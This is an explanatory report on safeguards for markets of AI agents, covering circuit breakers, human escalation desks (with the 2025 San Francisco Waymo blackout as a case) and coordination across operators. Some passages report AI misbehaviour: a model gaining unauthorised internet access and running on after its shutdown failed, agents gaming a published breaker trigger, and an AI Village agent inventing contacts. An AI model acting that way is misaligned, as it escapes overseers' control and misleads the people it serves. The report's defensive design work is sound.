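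Some economists think halts can prevent the same kind of rush. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model investors who may suddenly need cash, now or later. Some who don't need cash now sell anyway because they expect a worse price if everyone has to sell later. If that later need never arises, the early selling was wasteful, and a halt could have prevented it. But a regulator can't easily tell these sellers from people who need cash today, so the best trigger level depends on which group is likely to be larger. The breaker should be loose if many people probably need cash now, and tight if a later shortage is fairly likely.

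The model may also explain what happened in China. If a later shortage is unlikely but possible, a tight breaker makes matters worse. It limits how far the price can fall, so early sellers lose less and more traders find it worthwhile to sell early. Bongaerts and colleagues also identify conditions in which a market should have no breaker.

### Which of these results apply to AI agents

The percentages reflect how much share prices normally move, so they do not transfer to markets of AI agents. Agents would still have an incentive to act before a halt if they know the level that triggers it, can see how close the market is to that level, and would lose something by being shut out. A buying agent whose factory needs bolts meets all three conditions if the market company publishes the trigger and the current number of orders. No study cited here tested whether language models behave this way,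 but an agent instructed to secure supplies could work out that it should order early.

Even a small magnet effect would make the trigger calculated above too sensitive. Suppose one agent in ten brings forward a single order whenever orders reach 1,200 in a minute. Those 50 extra orders trip the breaker at 1,250, so the effective trigger is 1,200. False trips rise from one in nearly seven years to about 17 a year. Chen and his co-authors warned in their 2017 draft that designers who rely on data from before a breaker exists can severely underestimate how often it will trip, and so set it too tight. The company should therefore treat its first estimate of the trip rate as a minimum and check it again once agents have learned about the breaker.

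One remedy is to keep details of a market's monitoring secret from all the agents in it, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, to prevent them from gaming it. Theoretical work by Subrahmanyam, described by Sifat and Mohamad, likewise suggests adding some randomness to halts so that traders cannot time their withdrawal. But each halt reveals roughly where the trigger level is, and people value predictable rules. Participants who at first questioned the early-morning halts of March 2020 came to appreciate the mechanism's certainty and simplicity. The market company can meet both needs by publishing what happens during a halt, so that operators can prepare, and varying the exact trigger slightly from day to day.

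Making the halt less disruptive is probably a better remedy, because it removes the reason to hurry. If urgent orders continue during a halt, a factory about to run out of bolts can still buy them. Xiang and Lu's finding about the day-long closure also favours short first halts. The federation found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single shares, so a breaker for one product should usually act before a breaker for the whole market.

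However, two safeguards can strengthen each other's pull. China also limits how far each share's price may rise or fall in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, a share's upper limit pulled six times as strongly when the market index came within 3 per cent of the level that trips the breaker. The result comes from a small group of shares, but a market company that adds a breaker for each product should check what agents do when both breakers are close to tripping.

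Of the reasons for halting trading, giving traders time to calm down applies least to AI agents. A language model does not become calmer during a 15-minute halt, and if it then receives the same information and instructions, it will probably place the same order. A halt helps only if something changes during it. *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2019) found something similar with human subjects. In a laboratory market where people feared a future shortage of buyers and gradually received news about it, halts could make people better off if the news was reliable, but could have perverse effects on trading if it was poor.

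Bongaerts and colleagues' argument applies well to panic buying. When stock looks low, an agent that needs nothing extra today may double its orders only because it fears that others will buy what is left. A halt removes the advantage of ordering first. But if a factory fire has created a real shortage, many of the extra orders reflect genuine need, and the breaker should be looser.

### Breakers for AI systems

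Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, with stronger responses to greater danger. Their suggested triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest responses raise transaction costs or limit the rate of requests for particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest pauses all non-essential activity. The proposal includes no trigger levels or test results, so a designer has to supply both.

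For the wholesale market, a breaker with three tiers might work like this:

| Tier | Trips when agents attempt | What the market does |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | More than 1,150 orders a minute, two minutes in a row | Delays orders beyond each agent's usual rate by ten minutes |
| 2 | More than 1,250 orders in a minute | Also refuses orders that only build up stock |
| 3 | More than 1,500 orders in a minute | Refuses everything except urgent orders |

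In the simple bell-curve example, the first tier would trip by accident about once a year, the second once in nearly seven years and the third practically never. A false trip of the first tier does little damage, so the company can set its threshold low. Breakers on individual agents need more care, because 500 of them with one false trip each a year would produce more than one a day.

Paul and Nandy measured the effect of circuit breakers, though in a much simpler kind of system. They first collected 150 reports of incidents in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. They then built a system with six components, including a search tool, a language model that writes answers and a program that coordinates the others. They injected one fault of each kind, 100 times with breakers and 100 times without,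 and counted how many components each failure reached. Breakers reduced the average from 3.8 components to 0.4, or by 89 per cent.

The breakers added less than two milliseconds to a request in normal operation. While one was open, the rest of the system received a prepared fallback answer for 30 seconds. This stopped the failure from spreading, but users still didn't get the real answer, so the 0.4 figure measures containment, not service.

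Paul and Nandy caution that they tested a single system under controlled conditions, and that production systems with 20 or more components, or with people involved in some steps, may fail in other ways. The result is also limited for agents of different operators, because the six components belonged to one owner and had no interests of their own. None could see that a breaker was about to open and rush to send requests first, or take its business elsewhere afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that breakers can stop a fault from passing down a chain, but it did not test how they perform during panic buying.

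Their warning about what a breaker measures applies to both. When an AI component fails, it usually reports success and returns a poor answer, so a breaker that counts only error codes does not trip. In 51 per cent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check, and people took an average of 4.2 days to notice, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. In the parts example, the false "sold out" message was a valid reply, so a breaker could have caught it only by comparing it with other information, such as the stock the supplier had reported a minute earlier.

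### Resuming without tripping again

Tomašev and colleagues would let a market return to full operation only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Stock exchanges instead reopen after a fixed time, whether or not anyone understands the fall. Waiting for an explanation prevents the market from resuming with the same problem, but the halt could last for hours. The prospect of a long halt may also strengthen the magnet effect. A reasonable compromise for the wholesale market is to end each halt after 15 minutes unless the company announces a specific reason to extend it, such as a faulty model that many agents share.

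Those 15 minutes are for improving the information agents have. If a rumoured shortage set off the buying, staff can ask suppliers to confirm their stock and publish the figures before trade resumes. Since October 2020, US index futures have reopened five minutes before shares after a halt, so share traders have a current price to go by. The wholesale market could similarly publish suppliers' new prices five minutes before it accepts routine orders.

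A 15-minute halt at the third tier would create a backlog of 13,500 non-urgent orders if agents still wanted to trade at their usual rate. If they sent all of these in the first minute after the halt, the breaker would trip again even though the panic was over. The company should cancel the 4,500 orders that only build up stock and let agents place them again later if they still want to. With room for 250 orders a minute on top of normal trade, the remaining 9,000 would take 36 minutes to clear. During that time, the breaker has to count new orders separately from the backlog, or the backlog would trip it again.

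## Handing decisions to people when many agents ask at once

In a crisis, a person has to make some of the decisions, such as whether a halt should last longer than 15 minutes or whether a factory really needs the 10,000 bolts its agent has just tried to buy. In the wholesale market, these cases go to ten reviewers, who together can settle five a minute. They can easily keep up on a normal day but would fall far behind in a panic.

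### What an escalation rule has to settle

A usable escalation rule specifies which cases go to a person, who that person is, what information the agent sends with the case, when the person must answer, and what the agent does while it waits. An instruction such as "ask a human if unsure" leaves most of these details unspecified.

| Part of the rule | Example in the wholesale market |
|--|--|
| Which cases | Orders above $2,000, and orders priced more than 10 per cent above the last confirmed price |
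| To whom | The operator's own staff if the question is whether the buyer needs the goods, and the market's reviewers if it is whether a supplier's message is true |
| With what information | The order, the reason for asking, the supplier's last confirmed stock and price, and the number of other agents with the same question |
| By when | Within five minutes, or sooner if the offer expires sooner |
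| Meanwhile | The agent holds this order, continues with others, and takes its default action when the time is up |

The two triggers in the first row work very differently in a crisis. An order above $2,000 depends on what one factory needs, so these orders arrive more or less independently. A price jump can affect all 500 agents in the same minute. For every trigger, the designer should ask how many agents could meet the condition at once. "Unsure" is especially risky as a trigger because agents that share a model may all become unsure about the same thing.

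Who reviews a case matters because each operator knows only its own needs and the market company sees only the overall pattern. If the rule sends a case to the wrong person, that reviewer has to either guess or pass it on, which makes the agent wait again.

### Why a desk sized for normal days fails

Normally the agents escalate 0.2 per cent of their orders, or 2 a minute, which keeps four of the ten reviewers busy. If the agents escalate independently, more than five cases arrive in only about one minute in 60, and the reviewers soon catch up.

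Suppose a rumour of a shortage makes prices jump, and the agents escalate 10 per cent of their orders. If 100 cases arrive each minute and the reviewers settle 5, the backlog grows by 95 a minute and reaches 950 after ten minutes. Clearing it takes 190 minutes if no more cases arrive, and more than five hours if the usual 2 a minute keep coming.

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, every minute of the surge adds 19 minutes to the wait. An agent that asks 30 seconds after the surge begins waits nine and a half minutes, and by then the price it asked about has probably changed.

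The desk reaches its limit when agents escalate 0.5 per cent of their orders, a rate that would still look tiny on a chart. Keeping up with 100 cases a minute would take 200 reviewers, 196 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the ten reviewers tried to keep up alone, they would have six seconds for each case instead of two minutes, and they would be approving orders without reading them.

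A year of normal records would show a desk with spare capacity, because agents had no common reason to ask on those days. The records would not reveal that the desk could be overwhelmed when many agents ask at once.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a staffed desk to answer its cars' requests for help when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. This is an unusually well-documented case of many agents asking people for help at once, although Waymo operated all the cars, so it was not a crisis between different companies' agents.

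A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote human assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

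In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 p.m. The cars' requests for human help then rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections on already congested streets. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service and began parking or recalling its cars.

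Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So the driving software could nearly always handle the situation, and much of the delay came from its requests for permission.

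The requests came in a spike, so the average workload would not have revealed the problem. Spread evenly over those 11 hours, 7,000 crossings are about 11 a minute. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). If there were as many in December and they had no other work, they could have spent more than six minutes on each crossing. But they also had cars in other cities to look after. The filing does not give the number of requests or the time each one took, so outsiders cannot tell how far the requests exceeded what the assistants could handle.

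In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that delays can also spiral because the industry often has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting. Meanwhile, every stationary car adds to the congestion, which can produce more requests. The surge can therefore grow with the backlog, unlike the fixed surge in the market calculation.

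### What happened to the people who called Waymo

City staff had their own Waymo hotline for emergency crews, and it failed as well. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), writing for the city's emergency services, counted 31 calls by 911 dispatchers to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day.

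One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher trying to have it moved was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first warned robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that the mayor eventually texted Waymo's chief executive about it and kept sending him locations for about three hours. This was a kind of escalation route, but it depended on the mayor having the chief executive's phone number.

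The city identified 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service but while its cars were still on the streets. The city acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also has an interest in the matter because it wants more data from the companies and more say over their emergency plans.

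On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency in the city and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. As in the blackout, it took a text from the mayor to get one. A company looking for near misses would have found this warning.

### The remedy, the critics and the regulators

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner than they did in December. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests and lets one person's decision replace hundreds of separate confirmations.

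Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar called its support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, rejected the idea that the event was unusual. "California loses power all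 the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Other experts quoted there suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog instead, but an earthquake could well cause both a backlog and a loss of connection.

Koopman's diagnosis fits the evidence, and it matters to designers because better driving software alone would not have removed the weakness. Waymo's remedy is convincing for power cuts but helps much less with a cause that nobody has a label for. KQED reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. Marking the region as blacked out would not have helped.

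Regulators have so far dealt more with emergency procedures than with the causes of the December stoppages. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August it approved the company's expansion to more of the state. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) finds the answers responsive but does not determine what went wrong in the blackout. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff ruled this outside the scope of the review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for road safety.

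Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, companies must answer hotline calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can send electronic orders to clear an area (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to 1 July. Electronic orders are more useful than calls in a surge because nobody at the company has to pick up a phone.

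Neither rule sets a time limit for answering the cars. Smith focuses on what a car does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place, he would class it as able to drive without a person ready to step in. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably put it a level lower. By the same standard, an agent in the wholesale market that stops all trading while it waits for one answer depends on its reviewers far more than its operator may realise.

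### How quickly people can take over

Even an available person needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles an hour, alternating between manual and automated control. When the car asked them to take over in a non-emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds if they had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds if they had been busy with another task.

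Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should allow for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Six seconds would be enough for roughly half of the distracted drivers. These drivers were also in an easier position than a market reviewer, because they sat at the controls of one vehicle, knew that a request would come, and could see the road. The times don't show whether they understood the situation when they resumed control.

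A hurried answer can also be wrong. All seven companies that replied to an inquiry by US Senator Ed Markey said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this. In the wholesale market, the program that enforces spending limits should therefore check a reviewer's approval just as it checks an agent's order.

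AI developers face the same delays with their own systems. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September 2026, monitoring at OpenAI flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

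Responding to a crisis means noticing the problem, deciding to act and stopping the agents. A fast halt shortens only the last step. Suppose the wholesale market's 15 minutes consist of four to notice a panic, ten to decide and one to stop the agents. With a limit of 4 orders a minute per agent, cutting the last step to 35 seconds reduces the exposure from $6 million to about $5.8 million. Halving the time to decide would instead reduce it by $2 million.

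### Comparing the remedies

The market company can deal with a surge in several ways. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive over ten minutes and none afterwards, and one case in ten is urgent. Of the 1,000, 900 raise one of six questions, such as whether a supplier has run out of bolts, and each question takes a reviewer ten minutes to answer properly. The other 100 are all different.

| Remedy | Time from the start until every case is settled | Main weakness |
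|--|--|--|
| None | 200 minutes | Most answers come too late |
| Grouping similar cases | 26 minutes | One wrong answer affects about 150 cases |
| One decision for many agents | 26 minutes | All 500 agents may act on it at once |
| Ten reserve reviewers after 15 minutes | 108 minutes | They arrive after the surge |
| Priority by harm | 200 minutes, but 20 for urgent cases | Agents can exaggerate the harm |
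| Default action after 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No person considers 925 of the cases |

Grouping saves a lot of time because a surge usually has a common cause. A program can sort cases by supplier, product and reason, and show the reviewer one question with 150 orders attached. But one of those orders could be a real emergency or a fraud, even if it looks like the others. The reviewer should therefore open a few cases from each group before answering, and the program should keep unusually large orders out of the groups.

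Making one decision for many agents takes the same work as deciding for one. If a supplier confirms that it has plenty of bolts, the market company can publish this to everyone, including agents that never asked and were about to buy in a panic. Waymo's regional marking works the same way. The published answer must also close the cases already in the queue, or reviewers will spend hours on questions that no longer matter. It should expire after a set period, and agents should resume trading at staggered times. If a decision affects several operators, they need an agreed way to make it, such as the shared telephone call US exchanges use before a halt.

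Reserve staff are one of the weakest remedies, though the most obvious. Ten extra people would double the desk's capacity when it needs to grow twentyfold, and they would need time to log in and find out what is happening. The operators' own staff would be a better reserve. If 500 operators each had one person available, 100 cases a minute would give each person one case every five minutes. They could decide whether their own factories need the goods, which would leave the market's reviewers to check what suppliers report. But small operators may have nobody available at 3 a.m.

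When reviewers take the most harmful cases first, no urgent case waits longer than ten minutes, compared with up to 190 if they take cases in the order they arrive. The queue is just as long, but the less urgent cases do more of the waiting. The people handling the worst cases should have no other duties. A separate telephone number is no substitute for separate staff, since San Francisco's dispatchers had their own line and still spent most of their time on it on hold.

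A default action that takes effect when a review times out is the only one of these remedies that works when no reviewer answers. OpenAI has used one for its own models. Under an August 2026 rule described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a flagged process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September failure shows why such a stop needs an independent backup.

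The timeout works better if the program removes each case from the queue when its time runs out. In the example, the reviewers then settle 75 cases in the 15 minutes before the last deadline passes. If expired cases stay in the queue and reviewers work through them in order, any agent that asks more than about 16 seconds into the surge gets its answer too late. Only about 26 cases are answered in time, and the reviewers spend most of their time on cases that have already expired.

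With the timeout in place, the default decides more than nine cases in ten, so its designer has more influence over the crisis than the reviewers do. Choosing this default involves the same considerations as choosing one for an agent that has lost its information. Giving urgent cases priority as well makes much better use of the few reviewers available, because the 75 cases they settle can then all be urgent, three-quarters of the urgent total.

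For a market with no record of crises, the timeout and the removal of expired cases should come first, since neither depends on what caused the surge. An alarm on the queue is almost as easy to add. If agents ask independently, 15 cases would practically never be waiting at once on a normal day, but the surge in the example would produce that many within about 15 seconds. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests rose. A surge that long in the wholesale market would leave 5,225 cases waiting, which is more than 17 hours of work.

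The timeout could let an operator push a doubtful order through by flooding the desk with trivial questions until the order's case expires. The default should therefore never approve an order that the agent could not have placed without asking, and the market company should limit how many cases each operator can have waiting. A limit of three would cap the whole queue at 1,500 cases and prevent any one operator from filling it alone.

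## Making safeguards work across independent operators

Suppose one operator in the wholesale market programs its agent never to double its orders in a panic. If the other 499 agents double theirs, suppliers receive 1,998 orders a minute instead of 2,000. The panic continues, and the cautious operator's factory may run out of bolts. A safeguard can also protect its owner by moving the harm elsewhere, as the second supplier's defence did in the parts example. Many safeguards against interaction crises therefore work only if competing organisations adopt compatible versions together.

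### Who can install each safeguard

Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Federated governance applies to the shared environments already described. In open environments, nobody governs the whole. The table applies these levels to the five kinds of safeguard.

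| Safeguard | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|--|--|--|--|
| Default action | The organisation sets it for all agents | Operators set their own, and the platform can check how they combine | Each operator sets its own without knowing the others' |
| Fallback protocol | The organisation designs both sides | The common rules specify it | Only agents that happen to support the same standard have one |
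| Rate limit | The organisation caps each agent and the total | Operators cap their agents, and the platform caps the total | Operators cap their agents, and nobody caps the total |
| Circuit breaker | The organisation can halt everything | The platform can halt trade on its own systems | An operator can halt only its own agents |
| Escalation | One desk can see the whole case | Operators' staff and the platform's reviewers each see part of it | An operator's staff see only their own side |

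The wholesale market is at the middle level. Reid and colleagues divide the common framework at this level into the infrastructure that carries agents' messages and an agreement that binds their operators. A limit of 4 orders a minute needs both. The infrastructure blocks the fifth order, and the agreement lets the market company penalise an operator that opens extra accounts to get around the limit.

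Companies can easily misjudge their level. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may think it governs the whole system. But if a customer sends an agent to ask the questions, the system includes an agent the firm does not control. The firm can shut down its own agent and any helpers that agent has started, but not the customer's agent.

Reid and colleagues advise operators in open environments to treat every unknown partner as untrusted. An operator can cap its agent's spending and keep the agent off platforms without adequate rules, but it cannot stop a cascade among other people's agents. As of August 2026, no standards body had brought operators together to plan halts across platforms. It was also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt and interrupted other companies' business.

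### Mismatched market rules in March 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic began, US financial exchanges had far better arrangements for coordinating with each other than operators of AI agents have. They had regulators and common rules for halting trading, and had had three decades to refine those rules. Even so, the four trading halts of March 2020 exposed several places where the exchanges' rules did not fit together.

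Futures on the S&P 500 trade almost around the clock, but outside share-trading hours CME, the main US futures exchange, did not let them fall more than 5 per cent. Trading could continue at or above that limit. The circuit breaker for shares, by contrast, halted trading after a 7 per cent fall, and only from 9:30 a.m. On 9, 12 and 16 March, futures reached their limit before the stock market opened, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares were about to open far enough down to trigger a halt, which was what they most needed to know.

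Meanwhile, shares in SPY, a large fund that follows the same index, kept trading at lower prices. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a reform proposal by the trading firm Optiver, reports gaps of more than 2 per cent between the fund and the futures. When the limit ended, the futures fell to match the fund every time. The limit had hidden the fall without preventing it, and investors who could trade only futures had to wait.

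The halts reached the markets by different routes. A central data processor received an updated index value every second. When the fall reached 7 per cent, the processor automatically sent a message, and the exchanges then halted trading in shares, funds and about 900,000 series of share options. CME did not subscribe to that data feed. According to the MWCB Working Group, CME staff learned of each halt on a shared telephone call and halted futures trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 futures contracts traded between the 7 per cent breach and CME's halt.

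CME let those trades stand, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began, nearly all on Nasdaq's markets. A trader who had bought options and sold futures to offset the risk could therefore have lost the options and been left with only the futures position.

Exchanges' rules also differed while trading was stopped. Cboe, which runs four share exchanges, accepted new orders for all shares on three of them during the halt of 18 March. The fourth rejected new orders for the shares listed on it until five minutes before reopening. Trading firms told the Working Group that such differences caused some uncertainty at first, which eased once they had been through the first halt.

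The telephone call compensated for some of these gaps. The New York Stock Exchange opened the call each time a halt looked likely, before the index had fallen 7 per cent, and emailed staff at the other exchanges, the clearing houses and both market regulators to alert them. The call stayed open until every share was trading again. Without it, CME might have taken much longer than a minute. But a delay that exchanges can tolerate could be expensive between agents, since each extra minute of a panic in the wholesale market can add $400,000 to the exposure.

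On 12 October 2020, CME raised its overnight limit from 5 to 7 per cent, matching the first halt level for shares, and added a second limit of 3.5 per cent that moves with the market. It also began reopening futures before shares after a halt. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the halt level for shares to 5 per cent instead, but rejected the idea because the low levels of 1997 had caused unnecessary halts. None of these changes gave CME an automatic link to the halt signal.

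Operators therefore need to match more than the level that triggers a halt. If two platforms for AI agents both halt at 1,250 orders a minute, they also need to agree on how to send the halt signal, what happens to orders already on their way, which trades they will cancel, and whether agents may queue orders during the halt. The exchanges discovered their differences on several of these points only when they used or rehearsed the rules, which is a good reason to hold joint drills.

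### When activity moves to another market

In theory, matching halts in two markets may still move trade from one to the other. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models a large "dominant" market and a smaller "satellite" market, with a circuit breaker that halts both. The prospect of a halt leads traders to switch from the large market to the small one. The large market then becomes less volatile but harder to trade in, while the small market becomes busier and more volatile.

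Judging a circuit breaker therefore requires evidence from both markets. Someone who looks only at the large market will see calmer prices and may conclude that the breaker works, when some of the volatility has moved to the other market.

Optiver's figures leave it unclear whether March 2020 is an example. Optiver found that SPY's share of combined trading in the fund and the futures rose from an average of 4 per cent to 20 per cent while the futures were at their limit. But total trading also fell, and Optiver gives inconsistent figures for how much. If the total halved, trading in the fund grew to two and a half times its average. If the total fell by 90 per cent, trading in the fund halved, and its share rose only because futures trading fell further. The difference in prices is much better evidence that the mismatch did damage.

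AI agents could switch markets faster than most human buyers, particularly if they already have accounts on several platforms. Suppose that for 15 minutes the wholesale market accepts only urgent orders. At the usual rate, it turns away 900 orders a minute. If a third of them go to a rival platform that normally handles 100 a minute, the rival receives 400. Its prices jump, its own circuit breaker may trip, and the agents move on to a third platform.

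The rival may not want to prevent this. With a fee of 1 per cent, the extra 300 orders a minute would earn it $9,000 during the halt. It can protect itself on its own by limiting how fast its total orders grow, but it has little reason to protect the first market.

Whether other platforms should stop when one does depends on the cause. If a faulty model is placing the orders, all platforms need to block the agents that use it. But if the first platform's message service has broken down, the others should stay open so that factories can still buy urgent parts. A shared signal therefore has to include the reason for the halt and which agents or products it covers, because a stop signal without those details could spread the damage.

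### Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

Suppose two large operators, A and B, place nearly all the orders in a market. Each can fit its agent with a brake that holds back sudden extra orders. A brake costs its operator $30,000 a year, mostly through false alarms that delay goods its factory needs. Each brake also prevents an average of $40,000 a year in losses from panic ordering, split equally between A and B.

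| | B installs a brake | B does not |
|--|--|--|
| A installs a brake | A gains $10,000, B gains $10,000 | A loses $10,000, B gains $20,000 |
| A does not | A gains $20,000, B loses $10,000 | Neither gains anything |

A is $10,000 a year better off without a brake whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both act on this, neither installs a brake, although both would gain if both did.

Two operators might still reach a deal, because each can see whether the other keeps to it. Without a deal, an operator would install a brake only if it would otherwise bear more than three-quarters of the losses the brake prevents. When there are many small operators, they are unlikely to reach a deal, and any one of them is unlikely to act alone. For example, the market-wide rate limit considered earlier would cost ten times as much as it could save any one of the 500 operators.

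Some safeguards cost the operator money when they work. For example, if selling agents learn to keep prices high together, their operators profit at the buyers' expense. Reid and colleagues conclude that the common rules must require monitoring for collusion, since no seller has a commercial reason to adopt it alone.

Other disagreements involve no such conflict. Buyers and sellers both gain if everyone means the same thing by "100 units". They only have to choose a meaning and publish it, so a voluntary standard may be enough.

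### Comparing the remedies

Platform rules are the most direct remedy. If the platform charged more than $10,000 a year to any operator without a brake, both A and B would do better to install one. The platform can also check compliance in its own software. Reid and colleagues point to research on shared resources such as fisheries, which communities have sustained with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each violation. The market company could start with a warning, then lower the operator's order limit, and suspend the agent only if the violations continued.

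However, a platform can enforce its rules only within its own boundaries. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Four agents then spent days looking for the list, even after people told them it did not exist. After months of similar fabrications, the organisers banned the agent that had invented the list, but the ban applied only in the Village. Strict platforms also risk losing customers to lax ones, so platforms can face the same dilemma as A and B.

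Liability would make an operator pay for the harm others suffer because it has no brake. In the example, A would owe B $20,000 a year. Installing the brake would then cost A $30,000 and save it $40,000. But it is hard to prove who caused what. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", and Reid and colleagues note that some harm arises from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step to blame. With 500 small operators, the amount each owes any other might be too small to be worth suing for.

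Better records would help with the larger claims. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions and that shared identities link the records of different companies. The signature commits the participant to one version of events, though it does not prove that an action happened. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires organisations to log the whole chain of actions within their own systems.

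An insurer that covers panic losses for both A and B would save $40,000 a year for each brake installed, so it could afford to offer either operator a discount of more than $30,000, enough to pay for installation. An insurer that covers only A would save $20,000 and could not afford that discount. Insurance therefore works best where one insurer, or a pool of them, covers most of a market. But a single panic could then produce claims from every customer on the same day, and there are no loss records to use in setting premiums. Early insurers will probably exclude panics or charge a lot to cover them.

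Standards make safeguards compatible, which no operator can do alone, but operators can still gain by leaving a safeguard out. Standards can also fragment. Reid and colleagues warn that if vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, agents built with their tools may be unable to use the same infrastructure.

Law can require a platform to halt trade even if it would rather keep the business diverted from rivals that have stopped. It can also protect companies that halt trade in good faith, and make clear to competition authorities that platforms which stop together are not conspiring to restrict supply. But laws take years to write and apply only within their jurisdiction, and Knight Capital's losses while the market access rule was in force show that a legal duty to have controls achieves little if nobody tests them.

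The US stock market combines several of these remedies. Exchanges write the halt rules, so people who know the systems choose the details, and SEC approval makes the rules binding on everyone. A different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees futures, and this division may have made the mismatch of 2020 easier to overlook. For agent markets, platform rules are the best place to start because a company can enforce them immediately. Halts across platforms will probably need legal backing.

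### What protocols, standards and laws required in late 2026

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different operators exchange messages and tasks. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools to each other. This protects business secrets but also means an operator cannot inspect its partner's safeguards through the protocol.

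Cancel Task is the protocol's closest operation to a stop signal. It cancels one task at a time, and Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* qualifies its effect with "if supported", so a sender cannot count on it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the protocol requires every operation, including cancellation, to be checked against what the caller is authorised to access. This prevents a rival from cancelling a buyer's tasks, but it also prevents the market company from cancelling them in an emergency unless the parties have given it access. If each of the 500 buying agents had four tasks open, stopping every task would take 2,000 cancellations from 500 different callers.

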